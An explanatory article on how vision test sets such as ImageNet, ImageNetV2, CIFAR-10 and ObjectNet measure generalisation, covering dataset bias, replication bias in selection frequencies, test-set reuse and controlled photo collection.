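# Designing vision datasets that measure real-world generalization rather than in-distribution accuracy

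## What does accuracy on a held-out test set measure?

Accuracy on an ordinary held-out test set measures in-distribution accuracy, the share of correct answers on images collected in the same way as the training images. A vision dataset supplies labelled images for both training and testing. For more than a decade, researchers have compared image classifiers, models that name the object in a photograph, mainly by their accuracy on these test images. Models with excellent scores often do much worse when the photographs come from another camera or another country, or show the object lying on its side. Dataset designers have therefore built test sets that measure how well a model performs under such changes.

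A classifier takes in an image's pixels and scores each class on a fixed list. During training, an algorithm runs through the labelled images many times, adjusting the model's parameters (the many numbers that control how it scores images) so that the right class scores higher. A large model can memorise its training images, so researchers hold some images back, usually at random, and count the model's correct answers on those. Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the labelled class has the highest score. Top-5 accuracy accepts the labelled class anywhere among the five highest. The two can differ widely. On the ImageNet benchmark, the best model tested in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) had a top-1 accuracy of 83% and a top-5 accuracy of 96%.

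The same paper, best known for a freshly collected ImageNet test set, spells out the assumption behind the procedure. Let *D* be the distribution from which images *x* and their labels *y* come, and let *f* be the classifier. Population accuracy is the probability that *f* names a new image from *D* correctly. Nobody can compute it, so researchers average over a finite test set *S* instead:

$$A_D(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x)=y], \qquad A_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

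Sampling error is the difference between accuracy on *S* and true accuracy that arises because *S* is a random sample. For *n* images and a true accuracy *p*, its standard deviation is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which is largest when *p* is one half. With 10,000 images, the standard deviation is at most half a percentage point, so the 95% interval is at most about ±1 point, a bound that Recht and colleagues also state. At 90% accuracy, the interval is ±0.6 points.

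That interval accounts only for random variation in which images were drawn from *D*. Collecting ten times as many test images from the same source would narrow it, but would provide no more information about accuracy on images from other sources.

Suppose that a dataset's chairs nearly all stand upright in living rooms, and that its bicycles stand in streets. Background and pose are nuisance factors, which are properties of the image that should not change the correct answer. Here the background is also a confound, because it varies with the label. A model can score well by recognising carpets and sofas. A cue like this, which predicts the label in one dataset but is not what the task is meant to test, is called a shortcut. A random split does not expose the shortcut, because living-room chairs appear in both the training and test sets.

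High test accuracy can hide frequent errors on uncommon images. Suppose 95% of the chair photographs in a test set are of the usual kind, and a model classifies 98% of those correctly but only 20% of the rest. Its test accuracy on chairs is 94.1%. In a warehouse where half the chairs are stacked or tipped over, its accuracy falls to 59% because the mix of images has changed. A difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is later used on is called a distribution shift. Images from the changed distribution are called out-of-distribution, always relative to a stated training set.

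### ImageNet and the photographs people share

Most of the evidence on this problem concerns ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. The organisers of the annual ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, picked 1,000 categories, none of which is an ancestor of another, so the list cannot contain both "dog" and "beagle". In the first year they drew categories at random and then removed obscure ones by hand.

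The ImageNet organisers collected pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and other search engines, using queries in several languages. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace then voted on whether each picture showed the named object, and the organisers kept those with enough agreement. Every image has a single label even if it shows several things, which is one reason for the lenient top-5 count. The 2012 edition has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers withheld the test labels. Most papers, as Recht and colleagues note, developed and tested models on the validation images, so "ImageNet accuracy" usually means accuracy on those 50,000 images.

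By that measure, progress was fast. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. The organisers then ended the classification contest.

A photograph goes through several rounds of selection before it enters a dataset collected from the web. Someone chose to take and share it, a search engine returned it for a query, and annotators agreed on what it showed. An overturned chair seen from behind is less likely to get through each step. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) pointed out that the object in such pictures is almost always in the centre, and that nearly all the mugs returned by an image search for "mug" had their handles on the right. To avoid such biases, ObjectNet, a later test set, used photographs that people were asked to take of household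 objects in unusual positions. Held-out images selected in the same way as the training images share their biases, so a model can depend on those biases without losing accuracy on the test set.

Whether a test set counts as "held out" also depends on the model. An ImageNet-trained model has learned from the dataset's 1,000 labels and can answer only with one of them. A web-trained model has learned from hundreds of millions or billions of internet images, usually with their captions. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one network that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another that does the same for text. Training pulls each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user puts each class name in a phrase such as "a photo of a chair", and the phrase whose vector is closest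 to the picture's gives the predicted class. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on the dataset's own labels. CLIP's zero-shot score on ImageNet is not strictly an in-distribution accuracy, since its training images were not chosen by ImageNet's selection process.

### Name That Dataset

If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, nobody could tell which dataset an image came from. Torralba and Efros tested this in an experiment called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets, including ImageNet, and trained a linear classifier on hand-designed image descriptors to identify which dataset an image came from. The best version was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

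A classifier can tell which dataset an image came from partly because some datasets deliberately collected street scenes and others single objects. But when the test was repeated with only cropped cars from five datasets, the classifier still named the source 61% of the time, against a chance level of 20%. The crops it told apart most easily suggest why. Those from Caltech-101 were strongly skewed toward side views and those from ImageNet toward racing cars, while those from PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, showed cars from less usual angles.

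How well a model trained on one dataset performs on another matters more than whether a model can recognise which dataset an image came from. Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with cars above those without.

| Training set | Tested on the same dataset | Average on the other five | Drop |
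|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% |
| Mean | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |

These drops reflect both what the classifier failed to learn and how hard the other datasets are. Scores can even rise on other datasets. A classifier for people trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on the other datasets, because Caltech-101 and MSRC are easy. A fairer comparison holds the test images fixed and changes the training set. On ImageNet's test images, classifiers for people trained on the other five datasets averaged 13.1, compared with 20.7 for the one trained on ImageNet. For cars, the scores were 29.4 and 57.4. Training on the matching dataset therefore helped, even where the raw drop was misleading.

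Torralba and Efros suspected several causes: datasets over-represent some kinds of scene (selection bias), photographers frame objects in similar ways (capture bias), and labellers disagree about where a category ends. They thought the most neglected cause was the negative set, the images that represent everything that is not a car. When they kept SUN09's cars but drew the negatives from all six datasets, average precision in finding cars fell from 67.6 to 53.8, because the original negatives had included too few things that look like cars.

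Their experiment cannot measure how far a dataset departs from the real world, as they acknowledge. That would require a sample of the world, which would itself be another dataset, perhaps with its own bias. Comparing datasets shows that they differ from each other, but not which is closer to what a deployed system will encounter.

### The same game with modern networks

Over the following decade, datasets grew from thousands of images to billions, but networks could still recognize their signatures. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the test with three collections built for training general-purpose models: YFCC (100 million Flickr photographs), CC (12 million captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (a billion image–text pairs from a crawl of the web). After training on a million images from each, a network named the source of 84.7% of unseen images,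 compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse as many labelled examples as they liked, averaged 45.4%. With six datasets, the network still reached 69.2%.

When Liu and He drew all three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone, the network could memorise small training sets perfectly but stayed at about 33% on new images, the level of chance. The real datasets must therefore differ in patterns that carry over to unseen images, though those patterns are harder to identify. Liu and He tried to remove invisible technical traces by blurring the images, adding noise, distorting colours and shrinking them. Accuracy mostly stayed between 75% and 81%, so they concluded that the network used more than low-level traces. Yet a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, far above the researchers' accuracy, which suggests that the task may not require understanding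 what the pictures show.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tested which image properties let a network identify the dataset an image came from. Their reference network scored 82.0% on full images. Accuracy was 73.2% with only the outlines of objects and 61.9% with only labelled boxes showing where objects were. A language model given only one-sentence machine-written captions scored 63.8%, and the average colour of each image alone gave 48.5%. People can also describe some of the differences in content. YFCC is full of outdoor scenes and people, while DataComp has more products on plain backgrounds. Zeng and colleagues suggest that DataComp inherited some of this bias from ImageNet, because its builders kept images that resembled ImageNet's.

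The main rebuttal, in Saleknia and Sabokrou's *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), is about image resolution. The three collections store images at different typical sizes, and shrinking them all to one size for training leaves faint marks that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou fed meaningless computer-generated textures to networks trained to identify which collection an image came from. Given 1,000 textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, each of the three networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. Resizing the real images an extra time cut accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.

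Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the images by visual content, without using the dataset labels, and checked whether the groups matched the source datasets. For the grouping they used DINOv2, a network trained without labels. The groups matched the sources for 47% of images, which they call near chance.

That last reading seems too strong. 47% is well above 33%, and grouping detects only the largest differences among images, so it could miss a real but smaller difference between sources. Image size also doesn't easily explain the 64% accuracy achieved from captions. But the texture evidence is hard to dispute. Both kinds of difference are present, and the 84.7% doesn't measure how much of either there is.

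If a classifier can tell which dataset an image came from, the datasets are not samples of one distribution. This does not show that the difference does any harm, because the classifier will use whichever difference is easiest to find, relevant or not. Training on one dataset and testing on another measures the harm more directly. Liu and He also did this, using a training task that needs no labels, and on each of six datasets, the network trained on that dataset did best.

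Technical traces may be harmful even though they have nothing to do with objects. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examined 47 networks, including ImageNet-trained and web-trained ones, and recovered facts such as the strength of JPEG compression from their outputs. The effect was strongest in CLIP-type models. For one CLIP model, 70.0% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone), compared with 53.1% for one ImageNet-trained model.

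In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) traced this sensitivity to the training data, where compression and camera settings correlate with content. Football photos, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. To test the cause, they recompressed ImageNet's training images and varied how often an image's compression setting matched its class. A weak correlation did no noticeable harm. As the correlation grew strong, accuracy fell on the original test images and rose on test images recompressed by the same rule.

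## Does a new test set built the same way give the same score?

When two teams build datasets separately, their images differ in so many ways that a model's lower score on one of the datasets is hard to interpret. Recht and colleagues tried to minimize those differences by repeating the procedure that had produced ImageNet's validation images. They then ran existing models on the resulting test set, ImageNetV2. Top-1 accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original validation images. Later work traced much of that drop to a statistical bias in how Recht and colleagues matched the new images to the old ones.

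### Building ImageNetV2

ImageNet's validation images come almost entirely from Flickr, so Recht and colleagues searched there too, using each category's WordNet synonyms as queries. They looked for photographs taken and uploaded in the year after the 2012 edition was released, because ImageNet's team might have used up the good pictures from earlier years. They sorted the results by upload date rather than relevance, since Flickr's relevance ranking may rely on models trained on ImageNet, which would favour pictures that such models already recognise. Where a category had too few usable pictures, they added a second year or translated the query into other languages. In total they collected 208,145 candidates.

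Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the candidates in grids of 48, with a definition of the category, and ticked every picture that showed the object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. Each grid also contained at least three validation images of the same category, so the same workers rated old and new pictures together. Recht and colleagues needed these ratings because ImageNet's papers do not give the level of agreement required for each category, and even a known threshold might not have carried over to a new group of workers.

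They then used the ratings to copy the original mix of easy and hard pictures. For each category, they sorted the rated validation images into five bins by selection frequency, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1. If 40% of a category's rated images fell between 0.6 and 0.8, four of its ten new pictures came from candidates in that bin. Matching each category separately matters because some categories are much clearer than others. Workers nearly always ticked the African elephants but often confused "nail", the fastener, with fingernails. The 10,000 chosen images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original validation images.

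Finally, Recht and colleagues checked every picture by hand, removing incorrect ones and near-duplicates and drawing replacements over 33 rounds. In one round, they noticed that about half the great white sharks were museum models or statues, a larger share than in ImageNet, and replaced some of them. Such choices are subjective, but they do not explain the fall in accuracy, because the checking raised the score of ResNet-50, a widely used network, by about four points. The team measured no model's accuracy until the set was final.

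### The drop and its possible causes

Let *S* be the original validation set and *S*′ the new one, and let *D* and *D*′ be the distributions behind them. For any model, the difference in accuracy splits into three parts:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling gap}}$$

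The adaptivity gap is how much accuracy on the original test set overstates accuracy on fresh images from the same distribution, because researchers have chosen models by their scores on that test set. The distribution gap comes from systematic differences between the original and new test sets. The sampling gap is the sampling error in accuracy on the new test set.

An 11-point drop is too large to attribute to chance, since even a 99.99% confidence interval for 10,000 images is at most about ±2 points. Recht and colleagues could not separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap using one model's score, so they compared models from a decade of research.

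| Model | Original accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

The ranking hardly changed, and a straight line fits the scores well. With accuracies in percent,

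$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

The 95% interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19. The line predicts 57.5% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a model that scored 70% on the original test set, and 68.6% for one that scored 80%. A 10-point improvement on the original test set therefore corresponded to an improvement of about 11 points on ImageNetV2.

### Overfitting from repeated use

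For years, researchers had used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to choose network designs and hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the size of each training step). If researchers keep the choices that happen to suit those images, a model can overfit to the test set without training on it.

In theory, reusing a test set could make its scores much less reliable. For *k* models chosen in advance and *n* test images, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an error bound for the test scores that grows only as √(log *k* / *n*). If each new model can depend on earlier scores, the bound becomes exponentially worse in *k* and guarantees nothing once *k* reaches *n*.

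Recht and colleagues found that the fitted line had a slope above 1, which is evidence against this kind of overfitting. Later models come after more rounds of tuning on the same images, so any overfitting should be worse in them. If their gains came only from fitting those images, they would do no better than older models on new ones, and the line would be flat. If only some of their gains came from this, the slope would be below 1.

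They found the same on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes. Experiments on it take little compute, so it has probably seen even more tuning. On a new CIFAR-10 test set of 2,000 images, models lost between 3 and 15 points, and the slope of new accuracy against original accuracy was 1.69. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that Yadav and Bottou released a new test set for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and saw no overfitting.

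Recht and colleagues point out that a slope above 1 doesn't rule out every form of overfitting. If tuning had added five points to every model's score on the old images, the whole line would move down without becoming flatter, and the models' ranking would stay the same. They write that researchers would probably need new images from exactly the original distribution to test for this, such as a part of the first collection that was never released.

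Recht and colleagues partly checked whether choosing models by their validation scores had inflated those scores. They moved ImageNet's validation images into the training set, held out 50,000 training images instead, and retrained ResNet-50, repeating this for five different held-out sets. Top-5 accuracy on these sets was between 92.55% and 92.62%, compared with 92.5% on the original validation images and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. Researchers had not been choosing models by their scores on the held-out images, so if such selection had inflated the original validation score by several points, accuracy on the held-out images should have been noticeably lower. But the check covered only one network, and the training images come from several search engines, which could make them slightly easier and hide a small inflation.

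Reuse may have done so little harm for several reasons. Researchers who respond only to convincing improvements may be limiting what they learn about the test images without intending to. The Ladder, an algorithm that Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, does much the same on purpose by releasing a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* explores another possibility, that models resemble each other, so a thousand of them offer far fewer than a thousand independent chances to fit the test set by luck. The number of classes may also help, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) examines why overfitting is harder when there are more possible labels.

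*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of automated research agents, recounts a related proposal by Arora and Zhang. They ask how much information it takes to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but nothing that could have leaked from the test set. If a short description is enough, the model can contain little that its designers learned from the test images.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much tuning on the test set inflates the test score. In each run, they trained a network with 30 random combinations of settings and picked the best combination twice, once by its score on separate validation images and once by its score on the test images. On CIFAR-10, tuning on the test set brought no gain in 48.3% of 240 runs, almost always because both methods picked the same settings. The average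 gain was roughly half the normal variation between runs. When all the networks were tuned on the test set, their ranking stayed essentially the same.

The inflation was still statistically significant, so a model tuned on the test set has an unfair advantage over one that wasn't. Thirty combinations is also very little tuning compared with years of work on ImageNet by many groups.

A meta-analysis of more than 100 competitions on the platform Kaggle found little severe overfitting, but the Ladder explanation for this assumes a single ranking. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) considers benchmarks that report several scores and let users weight them as they like. Many more submissions can then be "the best" under some weighting, and each can reveal something about the test data. With a fixed number of criteria, the test-set size needed in the worst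 case grows as log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. It grows as √*k* once the number of criteria is around log *k*.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. In 95% of trials with feedback on separate tasks, their attack ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones, compared with 49% of trials with only an overall score as feedback. These attacks were deliberate and used thousands of submissions, and it remains unknown how often ordinary development causes the same problem. The problem could affect vision benchmarks that report separate scores for different backgrounds, poses or countries.

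### How the selection rule changes the score

If overfitting did not cause most of the drop on ImageNetV2, the new images must differ systematically from the original ones. Recht and colleagues showed how easily this can happen by building two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates. They changed only the rule for choosing ten pictures per category, and again removed incorrect images by hand.

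| Selection rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Average change in top-5 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Any images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| The ten images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

Changing the rule moved average top-1 accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks tested (the standard image classifiers at the time), excluding AlexNet and a few models designed to match it. A reader would conclude from the most frequently selected pictures that ImageNet models generalise to new photographs with no loss, but on the matched pictures the same models appear to lose about five years of progress, judging by the top-5 scores of past ImageNet winners.

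In the table, models do worse on the images chosen with a cutoff of 0.7 than on the original validation images, even though the new images have a much higher average selection frequency (0.85 compared with 0.71). Either something other than selection frequency makes the new images harder, or the two averages are not comparable.

Recht and colleagues found very little visible difference between the old and new CIFAR-10 images. They trained networks to tell the two test sets apart, much as in "Name That Dataset", and the best was right only 53.1% of the time, which is within sampling error of guessing. But they had only 3,200 training images, so the networks could have missed a subtle difference.

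Recht and colleagues also asked nine graduate students to label the images in each set that the most models had got wrong. On average, the students scored 0.8 points higher on the new images. This suggests the new images were not harder for people, though the experiment included only 115 of them and Recht and colleagues call it preliminary. It also doesn't show whether people find ImageNetV2 harder than ImageNet.

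### Matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching step. A selection frequency based on ten workers is an estimate of the share of all workers who would select the picture. The errors in this estimate average out to zero for any given picture, but not across pictures that were chosen because of their estimates.

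Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. Suppose you flip every coin ten times and, from the fair pile, keep only the coins that land heads every time. Those fair coins now have the same record as the trick coins, but only about half of them will land heads on the next flip.

Many of the Flickr candidates are poor pictures of their category, so one that seven or eight out of ten workers ticked was probably lucky. The same score is less likely to be luck for an ImageNet image, because ImageNet's images had already passed one round of selection. If a builder pairs a candidate with an ImageNet image that has the same *measured* frequency, the candidate's true frequency will tend to be lower.

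A simple model shows the size of the effect. A Beta(α, β) distribution describes a quantity between 0 and 1 and has mean α/(α+β). Let *s* be a picture's true selection frequency, and suppose it follows a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates and a Beta(α+1, β) distribution among ImageNet's images. With α = β = 2, *s* averages 0.5 among the candidates and 0.6 among ImageNet's images.

Suppose first that the builders know *s* exactly. They can reproduce ImageNet's distribution by keeping each candidate with a probability proportional to the ratio of the two densities, which here is 2*s*. In practice, they know only that *k* of *n* workers ticked the picture, so they have to use the ratio for *k* instead. For *n* = 10, it is

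$$\frac{p_{\text{ImageNet}}(k)}{p_{\text{Flickr}}(k)} = \frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{k+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta} = \frac{k+2}{7}$$

A picture with true frequency *s* gets 10*s* ticks on average, so its average weight is (10*s* + 2)/7. For a hard picture with *s* = 0.2, this is 0.57 when it should be 0.40. For an easy one with *s* = 0.9, it is 1.57 when it should be 1.80. The replica therefore ends up with too many hard pictures and too few easy ones. Multiplying the weight by the candidates' density gives a mixture of the two distributions:

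$$p_{\text{replica}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With ten workers, the replica is a mixture of 10/14 target distribution and 4/14 unfiltered candidate pool. Its mean is (10/14 × 0.6) + (4/14 × 0.5) = 0.571 instead of 0.600. With 40 workers the mean would be 0.591, and the bias would disappear only with infinitely many. Rechecking the original ten votes would not reveal the problem, because those votes match ImageNet's by construction.

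Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes by having 40 workers rate each image in ImageNetV2 and in a sample of the original validation set. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas in the first study ImageNetV2's had been two points higher than the original's.

Both averages were higher than before, perhaps because Engstrom and colleagues hired only workers with a good record, paid them more, and showed them grids with more suitable pictures. Workers could not tell which dataset an image came from, so these changes should have affected both sets about equally.

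The reversal could still be due to a different group of workers, so Engstrom and colleagues also reanalysed the original votes. They repeated the matching with five votes per candidate and held out the rest as a fresh measurement. The replica's average frequency was 0.71 on the votes used for matching but 0.69 on the held-out votes. Using five votes per image instead of the ten available also widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts for noisier measurements.

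This bias may also explain the odd result for the images chosen with a cutoff of 0.7. Their average of 0.85 is probably too high because it comes from the same votes used to choose them, whereas the original images' average of 0.71 comes from votes that weren't used to choose those images.

### The unexplained remainder

To find out how much of the accuracy drop the bias explains, Engstrom and colleagues estimated how models would do on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. The uncorrected drop averaged 11.7 points across their models. It fell to 5.7 points when they used the new 40-worker ratings to give ImageNetV2's easier images more weight.

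Those ratings are still noisy, so some of the bias remains in that figure. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates bias by leaving out one observation at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Fitting smooth curves to the true selection frequencies and to accuracy at each frequency left 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained.

The remainder depends on the method, and it could be smaller still. None of the three estimates accounts for some workers ticking more freely than others. ImageNet's pictures also had to satisfy both the original workers and those who rated them years later, while ImageNetV2's had to satisfy only the later workers. That would make ImageNet's pictures clearer even if everything else were equal. Engstrom and colleagues could not measure either effect.

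The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. With the adjusted scores, the slope is 1.01 ± 0.09, so there is no longer good evidence that newer models gain more on new images than on old ones. Gains on the old images still seem to carry over to the new ones roughly one for one, which is hard to reconcile with severe overfitting. But the form of overfitting that Recht and colleagues could not exclude would also produce a slope of 1 and a small, constant drop. Their experiment with held-out training images is some evidence against this form, though it could have missed an effect of a point or two.

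It is also unclear how to interpret the eight points that the bias does explain. The models really do get more of ImageNetV2's images wrong, but the corrected result no longer supports the claim that they do much worse on new images that people find just as easy to recognise.

Errors on less frequently selected images may reflect a weakness in the models or a fault in the test, depending on why workers passed over those images. A good classifier should still recognize an object that is small or in an unusual pose. An ambiguous category or a wrong label is a fault in the test, and some of the ImageNet images that no worker ticked appear to be mislabelled. Selection frequency combines all of these reasons in one number, so even perfect matching on it cannot show which properties of a photograph cause a model to fail.

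## How can photographs be collected with background, pose and viewpoint controlled?

To learn which properties of a photograph make a model fail, a dataset builder can choose those properties before anyone takes the picture. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues did this for the 50,000 photographs of household objects in *ObjectNet* (2019). They borrowed the idea of a control from other sciences, where experimenters remove confounds so that a subject cannot do well by exploiting a trivial correlation.

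Let *y* be the class of an object and let *z* be the conditions of the photograph, here the room, the camera angle and the object's rotation. In photographs from the web, *z* depends on *y*, since plates are mostly in kitchens and chairs mostly stand upright. A control gives every class the same mix of conditions, and by Bayes' rule the conditions then carry no information about the class:

$$p(z \mid y) = p(z)\ \text{ for every } y \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(y \mid z) = p(y)$$

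A model may still have learned to associate plates with kitchen counters. In a test set built this way, that association does not raise its score and can cause errors when a plate lies on a bed.

### Collecting the photographs

Barbu and colleagues listed 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 for reasons such as being hard to move (beds), unsafe to handle (fire alarms) or hard to agree on (armbands), and another 52, such as golf clubs, because too few people had them. That left 313 classes.

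Workers on Mechanical Turk took the photographs in their own homes. For each photograph, an app offered a worker ten objects, and the worker picked one that was at hand or asked for ten more. To keep common objects from dominating the dataset, the app offered each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. The final classes have about 160 photographs each, with a standard deviation of 44.

The app then randomly assigned one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. The team had spread the rotations evenly over a sphere, then moved any that were close to the equator or a pole exactly onto it.

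Few people can follow a written description of a 3D rotation, so the app showed a rectangular box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation rotated the box from the object's usual pose to the requested one, and a second animation showed where to hold the phone. The box then stayed on the camera screen so the worker could line up the object with it. Workers got within about 20 degrees of the requested rotation, depending on the axis. Objects with rotational symmetry needed only one labelled axis, and balls needed none.

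Workers got a description of one to four words for each object they had to find, not a picture, because a picture of one mug would have sent them looking for similar mugs. The team supplied rough sketches only for forks and spoons, because people disagreed so much about which side was which. The labelled faces introduced a slight bias, since a worker whose stool had no obvious front might have chosen another chair.

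According to MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models*, designing the dataset and the app took three years, and gathering the photographs took another year. Each photograph took about a minute and a half, and workers earned around $10 an hour, so wages came to roughly $24,000 for all the photographs submitted, or 48 cents for each one in the final dataset. This excludes the cost of building the app and checking the results.

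### Rejected photographs and remaining biases

The team received 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and rejected about 48% of them after checking each one by hand. About 23% showed a screen, because workers who did not have the object photographed a picture of it. Another 20% came from centralised workplaces, where many workers would have used the same backgrounds. About 10% showed the wrong room, a face or other private information. Some photographs had more than one of these faults. MIT News reports that some workers, trying to be helpful, labelled their objects or staged them against white backgrounds.

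The checkers rejected a photograph only if it clearly broke the instructions, so a picture could stay in the dataset even if the object was hard to recognise. ImageNet's requirement that annotators agree had removed many such pictures. Barbu and colleagues could be lenient because they knew what each worker had been asked to photograph. They also found that workers tended to do either nearly all of their tasks correctly or nearly all of them wrongly, which gave some assurance that an unrecognisable object from a reliable worker was the one requested.

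Rejection can nevertheless undo part of the randomization, much as dropouts can unbalance a medical trial. Among the photographs kept, the mix of conditions in a class is

$$p(z \mid y, \text{kept}) \propto p(z)\; p(\text{kept} \mid y, z)$$

If workers succeed with 80% of requests for an upright chair but only 40% of requests for an upside-down one, equal numbers of requests will produce twice as many upright chairs, and uprightness will again be a weak clue to the class. Barbu and colleagues warn that this happened to some extent. The distribution they published is of the rotations requested, and they expect the distribution in the collected photographs to be less uniform.

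They admit several other biases. Every object is an indoor object that a person can pick up and turn without danger or damage. Some classes come mostly in certain colours, some objects are more likely to be photographed in someone's hand, and the photographs may not cover all the shapes and textures in a class. Before the labels were checked, rare classes were also mislabelled more often.

One of ObjectNet's NeurIPS 2019 reviewers objected that the dataset did not control occlusion (one object partly hiding another) or clutter, and that its unnatural or hand-held poses were a new bias. In Mayo, Lu and colleagues' *Growing ObjectNet* (2022), the team said its next version would address occlusion. Their early experiments suggested that models adapt easily to artificial occlusion but not to real occlusion, probably because the outline of a real obstructing object is harder to make out.

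### Rules against training on the test set

ObjectNet has no training set, so that models cannot learn any biases its photographs share. According to Hugging Face's *ObjectNet* page, the dataset's licence allows research and commercial use of the images but forbids using them to tune the parameters of any model.

Barbu and colleagues also put a one-pixel red border around every image. Anyone testing a model has to remove the border first, and anyone posting an image online has to leave it on. The border is meant to help researchers check, using reverse image search, whether an image has leaked into a training set. Such leaks had happened before, as when a popular dataset of bird photographs turned out to share images with ImageNet.

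Researchers can follow these rules and still overfit by choosing models according to their ObjectNet scores. The builders proposed replacing the photographs regularly, which their automated app would make easier.

### The drop in accuracy

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained models from 2012 to 2018, from AlexNet to PNASNet, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet's pictures of those classes. Newer models did better on both datasets, but the gap did not narrow. Mayo and colleagues report that web-trained models such as CLIP later narrowed it considerably.

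People do not seem to find the photographs much harder than ImageNet's. In a preliminary test, seven annotators named the objects in each scene correctly about 95% of the time. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger, later experiment by the same team. Participants saw pictures from both datasets, cropped around the object, and picked one of 50 classes. With ten seconds to look, twelve people in a laboratory were nearly 100% accurate, while online workers scored about ten points lower. Neither group showed a gap between the two datasets. The cropping removed clutter and the 50 classes were chosen to be dissimilar, so the task was easier than naming the object in a whole photograph.

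ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in more than its controlled backgrounds, poses and viewpoints. Paid workers took its pictures on phones, often in dim rooms, and according to MIT News, many were taken outside the United States, where ripe oranges may be green. A large drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet therefore doesn't establish that background, pose and viewpoint caused it.

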